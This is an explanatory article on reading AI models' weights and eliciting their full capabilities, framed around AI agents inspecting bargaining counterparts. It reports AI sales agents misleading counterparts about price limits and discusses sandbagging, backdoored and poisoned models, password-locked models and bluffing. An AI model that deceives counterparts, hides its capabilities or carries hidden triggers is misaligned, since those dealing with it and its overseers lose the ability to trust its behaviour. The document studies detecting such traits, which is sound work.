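# What interpretability can read from an AI model's weights: capabilities, goals and reservation values

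## What does it mean to read a model's strength or its reservation value?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network computes, and why it behaves as it does, by examining its internal numbers as well as its outputs. Developers and auditors usually use it to find out whether a model is safe, but one AI agent could in principle use the same methods to examine another. Game theorists have studied an idealised version of this situation since the early 2000s under the name open-source game theory, in which each player can read its opponent's program before choosing a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes model weights among the things a player might read, alongside software code and company bylaws. It adds that players in most practical settings see only part of one another.

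Suppose two companies each send an AI agent to settle a dispute, and each agent can inspect the other's model. Each agent would want to know how strong its counterpart is, what goals it has, and the worst deal it would accept, which is called its reservation value. This information matters because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains, a bargainer who is unsure about the other side has to weigh the reward of a tougher demand against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes the two sides make incompatible demands and lose a deal that both would have preferred.

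### Weights, activations and a forward pass

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. A very small one might have two inputs, two hidden units (neurons) and one output. The first neuron multiplies the inputs by 1 and −1 and adds the results. The second does the same with 0.5 and 1. If a neuron's total is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step called a ReLU. To get the output, the network multiplies the first neuron's value by 3 and the second's by −1, then adds the results.

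For the input (2, 1), the first neuron gives 2 − 1 = 1, the second gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. For the input (1, 2), the first neuron's total of −1 becomes 0, the second gives 2.5, and the output is −2.5.

The six multipliers (1, −1, 0.5, 1, 3 and −1) are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The intermediate values (1 and 2 in the first case, 0 and 2.5 in the second) are activations, which exist only while the network processes an input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

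A large language model works the same way with billions of weights. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how software cuts the text into tokens (one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can see every number in this process, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

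### Four levels of access

How much an inspector can learn depends first on what the inspector can do with the model. Four levels matter for bargaining.

1. **The weights as bare numbers.** The inspector has the file and never runs it. Any conclusion at this level is a weights-only reading. Even the toy network shows one obstacle: swap its two neurons and the file lists the same six numbers in a different order, yet the network computes exactly the same function, a redundancy that Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, treat as basic to the field.
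2. **Running the model and recording activations.** The inspector chooses inputs, watches the outputs and stores the intermediate values. The choice of inputs becomes important here, since a model computes nothing about a situation that nobody presents to it.
3. **Retraining it.** The inspector trains the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and observes what changes. If a little training brings out an ability that the model had never shown, the ability was probably latent, meaning that most of what it needs was already in the weights.
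4. **Comparing it with an earlier version or its training data.** The inspector subtracts one set of weights from another to see what a round of training altered, or searches the data for the origin of a behaviour.

An inspector with the weights and enough computing power can do everything in the first three. The fourth requires material that the weights file does not contain, so the inspector needs either the developer's cooperation or a public predecessor of the model.

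Published schemes, mostly written for auditors and investigators, divide access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals, plus fine-tuning on one's own data) and white-box access (all activations, and full control over how fine-tuning works). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes earlier checkpoints and training data in white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data in a separate category called "outside-the-box". It is therefore unclear whether an inspector promised white-box access could make comparisons at all.

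In practice, outsiders get much less access than this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers rarely if ever give evaluators a model's internals or training data. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A commercial rival would presumably get even less, unless the model's weights are public.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and elicitation

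A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Most probes are linear and compute Wh + b, where h is the list of activations and a researcher fits W and b on labelled examples. In the toy network, a probe that puts weight 1 on the first neuron, weight 0 on the second and sets b to −0.5 gives 0.5 for the input (2, 1) and −0.5 for (1, 2), so its sign tells the two apart. Keller and Eisenmann describe a more useful case, in which Bürger and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on true and false statements. With some preprocessing, a classifier on the twelfth layer separated true statements from false ones in a test set with 94% accuracy. High accuracy shows that information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model has learned to represent it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*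 (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation in which a network with random, untrained weights did as well under a linear probe as a trained one once it had about 100 hidden units, even though the probed quantities explained only about a fifth of the variation in its activations. The paper's tests on real networks used vision models, but the mathematics applies more generally. Given enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity.

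Unlike a probe, which can find only what the researcher thought to label, a sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is the most common tool for dictionary learning, which splits activations into many separate features that a person can try to name. This helps because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The autoencoder is a small network in which an encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of features, f = ReLU(Wx + b), and a decoder tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of those features. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer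 than 300 were active on a token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and the team could steer the model's behaviour by changing the strength of individual features. The decomposition was far from complete. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

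Elicitation works on behaviour, by prompting a model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it to bring out its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and setups in which copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A score therefore always depends on both the model and the effort put into elicitation, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its own results as a conservative lower bound. Elicitation must also deal with sandbagging, where a model performs below its capability on a test, either intentionally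 or because someone trained it to. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted remedy, and a strong one, since it needs only a small number of correct demonstrations.

### Capability and goal

Capability, the technical counterpart of "strength", is what a model can do on a task when it is well prompted, trained and equipped for it. A model that refuses to write malware but would write it competently after an hour of fine-tuning has that capability. A goal is what a model's behaviour tends to bring about across situations. This definition leaves open whether the model wants anything the way a person does, and a model may have no stable goal if its behaviour just follows its latest instructions.

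A model can be capable of something without having the goal of doing it. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking, and cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. For a bargaining agent, the ability to write a convincing false invoice is a capability, while whether it sends false invoices whenever a sale depends on them is a question about its goals. One good forgery is enough to prove the capability, though a failed attempt proves little. A goal appears only as a pattern over many situations, some of which the inspector will not have thought to try.

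### Reservation value: p − c

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines a reservation price as the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. This price usually depends on what each side could get elsewhere. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer can get a kilogram of rice on the open market for $2 and a seller can sell it there for $1, so any price in between leaves both better off than walking away.

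Sometimes the alternative to a deal is a fight, such as a lawsuit, a price war or an armed conflict. The simplest model of that case comes from the study of international relations, where Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used it to ask why states fight at all. Set the value of the prize at 1. A party that fights wins the prize with probability p, gets nothing otherwise, and pays a cost c either way. Its expected value for fighting is

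p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c = p − c.

A sensible party won't settle for less than it expects to get from a fight, so its reservation value is p − c. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the party will accept any share above 0.5 and refuse anything lower. In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100, and either can force a fight that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so neither should settle for less.

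The p in this formula depends on the strength of both sides. The same model might have p = 0.9 against one opponent and 0.3 against another, so an inspector who has measured the counterpart's capability still needs a good estimate of their own side's capability and some idea of how the two would determine the chance of winning the contest.

The cost term c reflects resolve, a party's willingness to bear the costs of conflict rather than concede, and a low c means high resolve. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) makes explicit that c is relative to the stakes by dividing the cost of the fight by the value of the prize to that party. If a fight costs $10 and the party values the prize at $100, c is 0.1. If the party valued the prize at only $20, c would be 0.5, and with p still at 0.6 it would settle for a tenth of the prize, though its strength would be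 the same. So c depends on the party's goals as well as on the damage a fight would do, and finding c requires knowing how much the party values the prize.

Strength and resolve are thus mixed together in one number, and different mixtures can give the same result:

| Chance of winning (p) | Cost relative to the prize (c) | Reservation value (p − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
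| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An inspector who learns that p is 0.6 can conclude that the reservation value is below 0.6, because fighting always involves some loss. How far below depends on c, so two parties of equal strength can have quite different reservation values, as the first and third rows show.

How much a reading of strength helps depends on what the inspector was unsure about beforehand. Suppose its estimates of p and c are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The uncertainty about p − c is then √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, and learning p exactly reduces it only to 0.2. If the two standard deviations were swapped, learning p would reduce it to 0.1. Human negotiators have sometimes been less sure of c than of p. Fey and Ramsay cite Britain in the 1930s, whose Foreign Office was relatively well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go to achieve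 his territorial aims.

### Two kinds of bluff

A bluff is a claim or act meant to make a counterpart overestimate one's strength or resolve. The earlier party with p = 0.6 and c = 0.1 bluffs about strength if it stages an impressive demonstration, perhaps with hidden outside help, so that the other side puts the party's chance of winning at 0.8 and its reservation value at 0.7. It bluffs about resolve if it is open about its strength but pretends it would lose almost nothing by fighting, say 0.02, which would make its reservation value 0.58. A good capability test could expose the bluff about strength but not the one about resolve.

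AI agents already misstate their limits in simple sales. In one negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides. The lowest price the seller could accept was $1.29, but it offered the goods at $1.95 and called that a "fair price". In negotiations where only one agent knew both limits, a model acting as judge rated that agent's honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie and 1 is misleading but technically true. Across five models, the average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3.

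An inspector who has a counterpart's weights might hope to check such claims directly by reading how capable the counterpart is, what it is trying to achieve, and when it would really walk away. Which of these can an inspector recover today?

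## What can be read from weights without running the model?

Weights-only reading would appeal to a bargaining agent because the inspector would not have to guess which inputs bring out the behaviour that matters, and a model that never runs cannot sandbag. Researchers have tried it on networks with a few hundred weights and on language models with billions, and the results depend heavily on the size of the network and the question being asked.

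### Predicting accuracy

Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) showed in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* that simple statistics of a small network's weights are enough to predict how well it scores on its task. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) report in *Weight Oracles* that these predictions had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

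Another tool, WeightWatcher, uses the spectrum of each weight matrix, the list of factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The first layer of the two-neuron network described earlier has a spectrum of 1.5 and 1. Before the ReLU, it stretches the input (1, −2) to 1.5 times its length and leaves the length of (2, 1) unchanged. WeightWatcher uses these spectra to predict trends in how well networks perform on new data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that it needs no training or test data. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) observed that much of the work on learning to read weights had tried to recover either test performance or the settings used in training.

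To build a predictor like Unterthiner's, researchers train many small networks on the same task, record each network's weights and score, and fit a model that predicts the score from the weights. Using this method on a bargaining counterpart would require many related models with known scores, and nobody has such a collection for a frontier model. Kabra and colleagues add that the method is unverified at the scale of large language models.

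By 2026 the best results on this kind of problem came from methods that do run the network. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) compares predictors that take in a network's weights with predictors that take in its responses to a fixed set of inputs. A predictor that works from weights has to learn to ignore differences that don't affect the function, such as the order of the neurons. Those differences don't change the responses. Sarangi and colleagues proved that for networks with smooth activation functions, the responses to almost any 2q + 1 inputs identify the function completely, where q is the number of weights, so 13 inputs are enough for a network with six weights. No finite set of inputs is enough for ReLU networks, because two such networks can agree on every tested input and differ somewhere in between.

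Recording the intermediate activations as well as the outputs greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. For simple networks with suitable smooth activation functions, it falls from about twice the number of weights to just over the width of the widest layer. HiddenProbe, a predictor built on this principle, achieved state-of-the-art results on several standard benchmarks for predicting network properties. So an inspector who has the weights and wants an accuracy figure should probably run the model.

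### Weight Oracles

Kabra and colleagues fed a network's weights to a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to get it to answer questions about the network. The networks they studied were single-layer transformers (the architecture behind large language models) with about 2,000 weights, and they sorted sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The team cut each weight matrix into rows. A learned projection turned each row of 8 or 16 numbers into the 2,048 numbers that Qwen uses for a token, and an added label marked which matrix the row came from.

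Training began with simulation, in which Qwen had to predict a target's output from its weights and an input. The curriculum started with multiplying random matrices by random vectors, moved on to the multiplications inside attention, and ended with real trained networks, which the researchers kept replacing so that Qwen could not memorise them. On the basic multiplication task, accuracy stayed near 10%, or chance, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%.

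Chaining several operations together was harder. When Qwen had to compute a whole block of the network in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that ignored the block's weights could score 45.1%, so Qwen had apparently learned a shortcut. To avoid this, the team had Qwen do only the multiplications, in five passes for each simulated run, while ordinary code did everything in between. The combined system reached 99% accuracy on networks it had not seen in training. This shows that a language model can take in weights accurately, but for an inspector it is just an inefficient way of running the network.

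The second half of the paper is closer to what an inspector needs. The team trained an oracle to answer 17 questions about a network, such as how accurate it is, whether it has dead neurons, and whether it has learned a shortcut for one particular input. The training networks had deliberate but harmless defects, such as added noise or amplified attention weights. None had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The team then tested the oracle on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, and combined its answers to 13 of the questions into one suspicion score.

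The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 on standard backdoors, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a mixture of four backdoor types, some of them designed to leave little trace in the weights, its AUROC was 0.81. A hand-made statistic did slightly better than the oracle on the type of backdoor it suited (0.93 against 0.89 in that comparison), but on a fainter version of the same backdoor it fell to 0.45, while the oracle scored 0.77.

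False alarms are a serious problem. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in twenty had a backdoor, about four alarms in five would be false. An alarm also doesn't identify the trigger or the behavior it sets off. The size limit is a more serious problem, because every row of weights takes up space in Qwen's input. Kabra and colleagues expect the direct approach to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

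### Asking a general-purpose model

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could read weights without special training. Four of the post's eight experiments were about reading weights. The post also covered writing and editing them, including an edit that raised a small Qwen model's maths score from 7.9% to 48.1%.

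In the simplest test, the team took four small networks that had learned to play video games, printed the roughly 17,000 weights of each as rows of text, and asked Astra which game the network played. Astra had no tools and no list of candidates, and it correctly named Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. As *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) summarises one case, Astra reasoned that the weights for the player's piece lay along the bottom row of the board, so the piece must be a paddle and the game Breakout. Astra also identified whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, although it sketched the shapes as outlines and the generators drew them filled.

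The next experiment used three language models of 7.2 million weights that predicted text one character at a time. The team removed the layers that turn characters into numbers and back, gave Astra a Python session for analysing the remaining arrays, and asked which language each model had learned. Astra correctly answered Python, English or romaji (Japanese in Latin letters) in all six attempts, though Maier notes that its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. Astra also had to find each model's copying heads. Attention heads are components that fetch information from earlier in the text, and copying heads use it to continue a pattern that has appeared before. Astra's list matched the measured heads exactly in all three models.

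The last reading experiment comes closest to testing for a goal. The team fine-tuned pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, so that one model in each pair was sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they were wrong. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone. The team then let Astra write test prompts and see which words each model attended to, but not the model's answers. Astra chose correctly for all three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

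In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated these experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using newly trained networks, more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance. Because the two models were tested on different networks, the table does not rank them.

| Question | Original networks | Help allowed | Astra, original post | Claude Opus 5.5, Kundu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which game does it play? | 17,000 weights | None | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
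| Which shape does it draw? | 24,000 weights | None | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Which language did it learn? | 7.2 million weights | Python | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which heads copy earlier text? | 7.2 million weights | Python | Exact in 3 of 3 networks | Measured head found in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Which of two is sycophantic? | 270 million weights each | Python | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
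| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million weights each | Python and limited runs | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 attempts |

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the MIT post presents two different techniques as one. Astra looked directly at raw numbers only in experiments on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment with a language model, it wrote Python programs, much as a human engineer would. The objection is fair, and it matters for understanding what goes on inside Astra. It matters less for a bargaining agent, which would presumably have a computer available. The important question for that agent is what it can learn before it has to run its counterpart.

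### Layout without mechanics

The game results are less surprising given the networks' input. Each network took in a 10 × 10 board split into separate channels, which the prompt labelled (one for the player's piece, another for moving objects, and so on). Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to measure the size of the weights attached to each square and plotted the result as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle shows up as a line along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognise. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) similarly reports that, in its experiments, language models never extracted anything from trained weights that a simple statistic of those weights did not capture.

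In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute tested how much more than layout Astra could recover. They first confirmed the original result. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts but did no better than guessing when the team shuffled the weights, so both models were using the weights they were given. The team then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment and asked Astra about each one three times.

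One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time, but it wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a piece moving down past hazards towards a target on the bottom row, but it did not identify the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger. In the third, the up and down buttons fire shots from a piece that stays on the middle row. Astra worked this out in one of three attempts. In the other two, it described the targets as things to collect.

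Goworek and colleagues attribute the pattern to training. If nothing ever appears on a square during training, the weights attached to that square stay close to their small starting values, so the first layer records where objects have been. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for a shorter time, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. The weights hold no such record of what the buttons do, which is a large gap for someone assessing an opponent.

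### Arithmetic and guesswork

Ahmed tested where the meaning in such readings comes from by having Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, read the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small pictures in ten classes. The standard class order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Claude recognised the dataset and noticed that the weights divide the outputs into those two groups.

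Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which leaves the network's computation and accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named them according to the standard order, mistaking automobile and truck for deer and horse. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. Claude calculates some real properties of the weights and fills in their meaning from datasets it remembers, an ability Ahmed describes as "local arithmetic plus dataset priors".

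Other networks in the paper fit this account. Claude was 70% confident that a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy classified animal photos, and it treated a feature that responded most to trees as evidence for frogs. Yet when Ahmed stopped a network after three training updates, Claude correctly inferred that it had received about three, without knowing what it had been trained on. These results come mostly from single runs with one model, and few readers of any kind could trace 125,000 weights by hand.

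Kundu's results show the same dependence on familiar answers. All 15 answers about the training language were "English". In another test, Kundu added unused inputs to networks trained on simple control problems so that their shape would not reveal the problem. The padded networks happened to have the same shape as networks for LunarLander, a well-known benchmark, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with a different shape, Claude was right in all seven attempts where it mentioned padding or unused inputs, and wrong in the other 21. The weights file contained evidence of the padding. In one correct attempt, Claude reasoned that an input that is always zero receives no training, so its weights should still have their initial pattern.

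Very small networks are easier to read completely. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable a 253-weight network that steers a tractor, and the control laws the models stated matched the network's measured behaviour. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, looked for the network size at which this stops working. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages and planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it still found the threshold but found a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three runs.

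With a tool for running calculations, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. But the tool could also run the network, and Astra did just as well when Liu and Yang hid the weights and let it see only the network's predictions. This result may not carry over to language models. The clinical networks had 20 inputs with stated meanings, so a few thousand test cases cover most of what they can do. A language model accepts any text, and an inspector who sees only its answers can easily miss a behaviour that depends on one unusual phrase. Access to the weights ought to help most in finding such behaviours.

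### Looking for hidden traits in language models

Kundu's success with the sycophantic models is the strongest evidence that a trait of this sort can be visible in the weights. Both models in each pair trained on the same questions, each of which came with an answer suggested by the user. One model learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat the suggestion. Claude multiplied weight matrices to estimate how strongly each attention head would copy an answer label, such as A or B, into the model's reply. By this estimate, some heads in the later layers of one model copied labels much more strongly than in the other. Claude picked that model as the sycophantic one and was right in all six attempts.

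There were only three pairs, and both attempts on each pair relied on the same evidence, so the result is closer to three correct answers than to six. The task was also easier than a real inspection. The honest models were no better than chance at the multiple-choice questions, so Claude was distinguishing a model that copied the user from one that didn't. Kundu supplied the table that links words to their internal representations, which made the label calculation possible. Most importantly, Claude knew which trait to look for and that exactly one of the two models had it. When Kundu tested whether the heads Claude had named paid unusual attention to the user's suggestion, none of those named from the weights alone passed, while all of those named after seeing attention patterns did.

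In harder tests, Goworek and colleagues trained two language models of 190 million weights, one of them on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could open the weights as text files but could not run any code. Told that one model was poisoned, it picked the right one in all 10 runs. When the team instead added the poison in a short round of training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

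Astra's explanations were less accurate than its choices. In the first case, it noticed that a few rarely used tokens had trained representations in one model and untouched ones in the other, and it concluded that those tokens were the trigger. According to the team, the difference more likely came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. In the second case, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that training had taught the model to stop writing early. It never found the keyword in either case.

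The team's next test is the closest to a bargaining problem. They trained four adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves, for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. Two gave the model a harmless personality, one gloomy and one that talked as if to a child. The other two made it lie constantly or try to run a scam. Given one harmless and one malicious adapter, Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in a hundred, though the 32 cases were not independent because they used only four adapters. Astra never described what the malicious adapters did, so an agent about to negotiate with the scammer would have been warned that something was wrong but would not have known whether to expect fraud, rudeness or bad advice. When the bad behaviour depended on a trigger, Astra did no better than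 chance, with 13 of 32 correct at one reasoning setting and 17 at a higher one.

In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (ICML 2026), Noël reported that in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the strongest directions of a single weight matrix controlled much of the model's sycophancy. A signal-to-noise ratio calculated from each layer's spectrum identified this matrix from the weights alone. Noël then tested the matrix's effect by changing it and running the models. Weakening its dominant direction steadily reduced how often a model sided with the user in forced-choice questions, and strengthening that direction produced sycophancy on neutral inputs. The spectra also showed whether sycophancy was concentrated in one layer or spread over many, which predicted whether editing a single layer would work.

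This result extends well beyond the toy networks to full-sized language models. It locates a known trait but does not establish from the weights that a model is sycophantic, or how often it gives in to the user. A strong direction in a matrix does not show which trait it affects, and the link to sycophancy came from changing the matrix and observing the model's answers. Weakening the direction a lot also affected the models' other abilities, so its effect is not limited to agreeing with people. It is unknown whether stubbornness or greed would leave a similar mark. To find either trait this way, an inspector would first have to run models that have it and learn what its mark looks like.

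### Facts about structure and facts about behaviour

Most of what researchers have recovered without running a network concerns how it is built or how training changed it. They can find which attention heads copy text, which inputs matter, roughly how long training lasted and which of two files looks odd. These facts leave traces in particular parts of the weights, where a calculation can detect them. A network's behavior in a given situation depends on many layers working together, and so far researchers have read it from the weights only for very small networks or for questions with two possible answers.

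*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests several models on ten weight-reading tasks that allow numerical analysis but no forward passes. The tasks include naming the environment a network learned in, finding copying heads, and working out from the change in the weights what concept a round of fine-tuning taught. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, and the weakest model, DeepSeek v4-flash, scored 0.470. These scores are lower bounds, because any run that the monitoring software flagged as possible cheating counts as zero until someone reviews it. This kind of reading is therefore already fairly reliable when the question has a definite structural answer.

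None of these experiments recovered anything like a reservation value from the weights of a language model. Whether a counterpart would accept 45% of a prize depends on how it responds to an offer in a conversation that has not happened yet. Strength looks somewhat easier to read, since accuracy and the amount of training both leave measurable traces in the weights. But the accuracy results come from families of small networks, and a score on one task is very different from the chance of winning a contest.

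There is also direct evidence that capability is hard to read from weights. In five further WeightBench tasks, the reader must judge whether editing the weights can produce a requested improvement. An edit can remove an obstacle to something the model has already learned, but Marasini and colleagues treat adding knowledge it never had as infeasible. The reader therefore has to tell a blocked ability from a missing one. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, which the paper equates with random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol, the best at the reading tasks, scored only 0.26. A bargainer needs this distinction to estimate p, because a counterpart with a blocked ability may become much stronger once someone removes the obstacle.

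## How is a model's full capability measured?

Running a model is a better way to tell a missing ability from a blocked one than reading its weights. An inspector can prompt the model for the ability in different ways, give it help, and retrain it a little to see whether the ability appears.

### From a plain question to fine-tuning

Suppose two companies are in a dispute that could go to court, and one company's agent wants to know how well the other company's agent can find errors in financial records. The first agent has a copy of the other agent's model and 200 sets of records with known errors. It would usually take four steps (the scores are made up).

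1. The agent asks the model to find the errors and tries several wordings. With the best wording, the model finds 30% of them.
2. The agent adds a few worked examples to the prompt, each with a correct list of errors, and the score rises to 40%.
3. It gives the model a spreadsheet program, more time to reason and several attempts at each case. The score is now 65%.
4. It fine-tunes the model on a few correct solutions and tests it on different records, which gives 70%.

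One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for the effort put into eliciting a model's capabilities to match the resources of the people who might misuse it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which differences in elicitation changed the results on some agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

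### Why the result is a lower bound

Let s(M, e) be the score that model M gets under elicitation procedure e, and let E be the set of all procedures that count as fair. The model's full capability is the highest score that any of them would produce:

C(M) = max s(M, e) over all e in E.

An inspector has time for only some of these procedures. Call the ones it tries T. What it measures is

Ĉ(M) = max s(M, e) over all e in T.

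Every procedure in T is also in E, so Ĉ(M) can't be higher than C(M). Trying one more procedure either raises the measurement or leaves it unchanged. If fine-tuning had scored only 60% in the example, the measured capability would have stayed at 65%. So a finding that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort put into eliciting that capability, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues.

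This matters to a bargainer because the error is always an underestimate. A counterpart with a 0.6 chance of winning a fight and a relative cost of 0.1 has a reservation value of 0.5. An inspector whose tests miss some of its ability might put its chance at 0.4, estimate a reservation value of 0.3, and offer 0.35, believing this is generous. The counterpart would refuse because the offer is below 0.5, and the two sides would fight.

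The set E has to exclude procedures that give the model the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of translating single words from French. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is fair, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

Scores are also noisy, so the highest of many scores tends to overstate true accuracy. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and the inspector tests each on a separate set of 100 questions, the best will score about 59% on average. The inspector should therefore retest the best-scoring procedure on new questions. Even the new score may overstate the model's capability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers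 to train on.

Finally, the inspector has to decide whether to measure the model's average performance or its best. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten looks weak on average, but if it can try ten times and recognise a correct solution, it will succeed about 65% of the time. To find the upper limit, *Open-World Evaluations* recommends a few closely supervised runs, with people stepping in when something irrelevant to the ability being measured, such as a CAPTCHA, stops the agent.

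### What holding the weights adds

An inspector who can only send messages to a model can do the first two steps and, depending on the interface, part of the third. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it requires either the weight file or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service. A private copy also lets inspectors run as many tests as they can pay for without the counterpart watching, and return to the original weights after each test.

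Fine-tuning takes more resources per question than prompting. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that developers can prompt the same model to evaluate many capabilities, while capability-specific fine-tuning trains a model for the task of interest. An inspector would have to decide which abilities matter in the coming contest before spending its budget on fine-tuning.

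### Password-locked models

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built them by training a strong model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Researchers can measure the model's true ability by using the password, then measure how much of that ability each elicitation method recovers without the password.

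Fine-tuning was very effective at recovering hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred correct answers, perhaps because each one carries so little information. Training on an easily recognisable subset of problems also recovered performance on the others.

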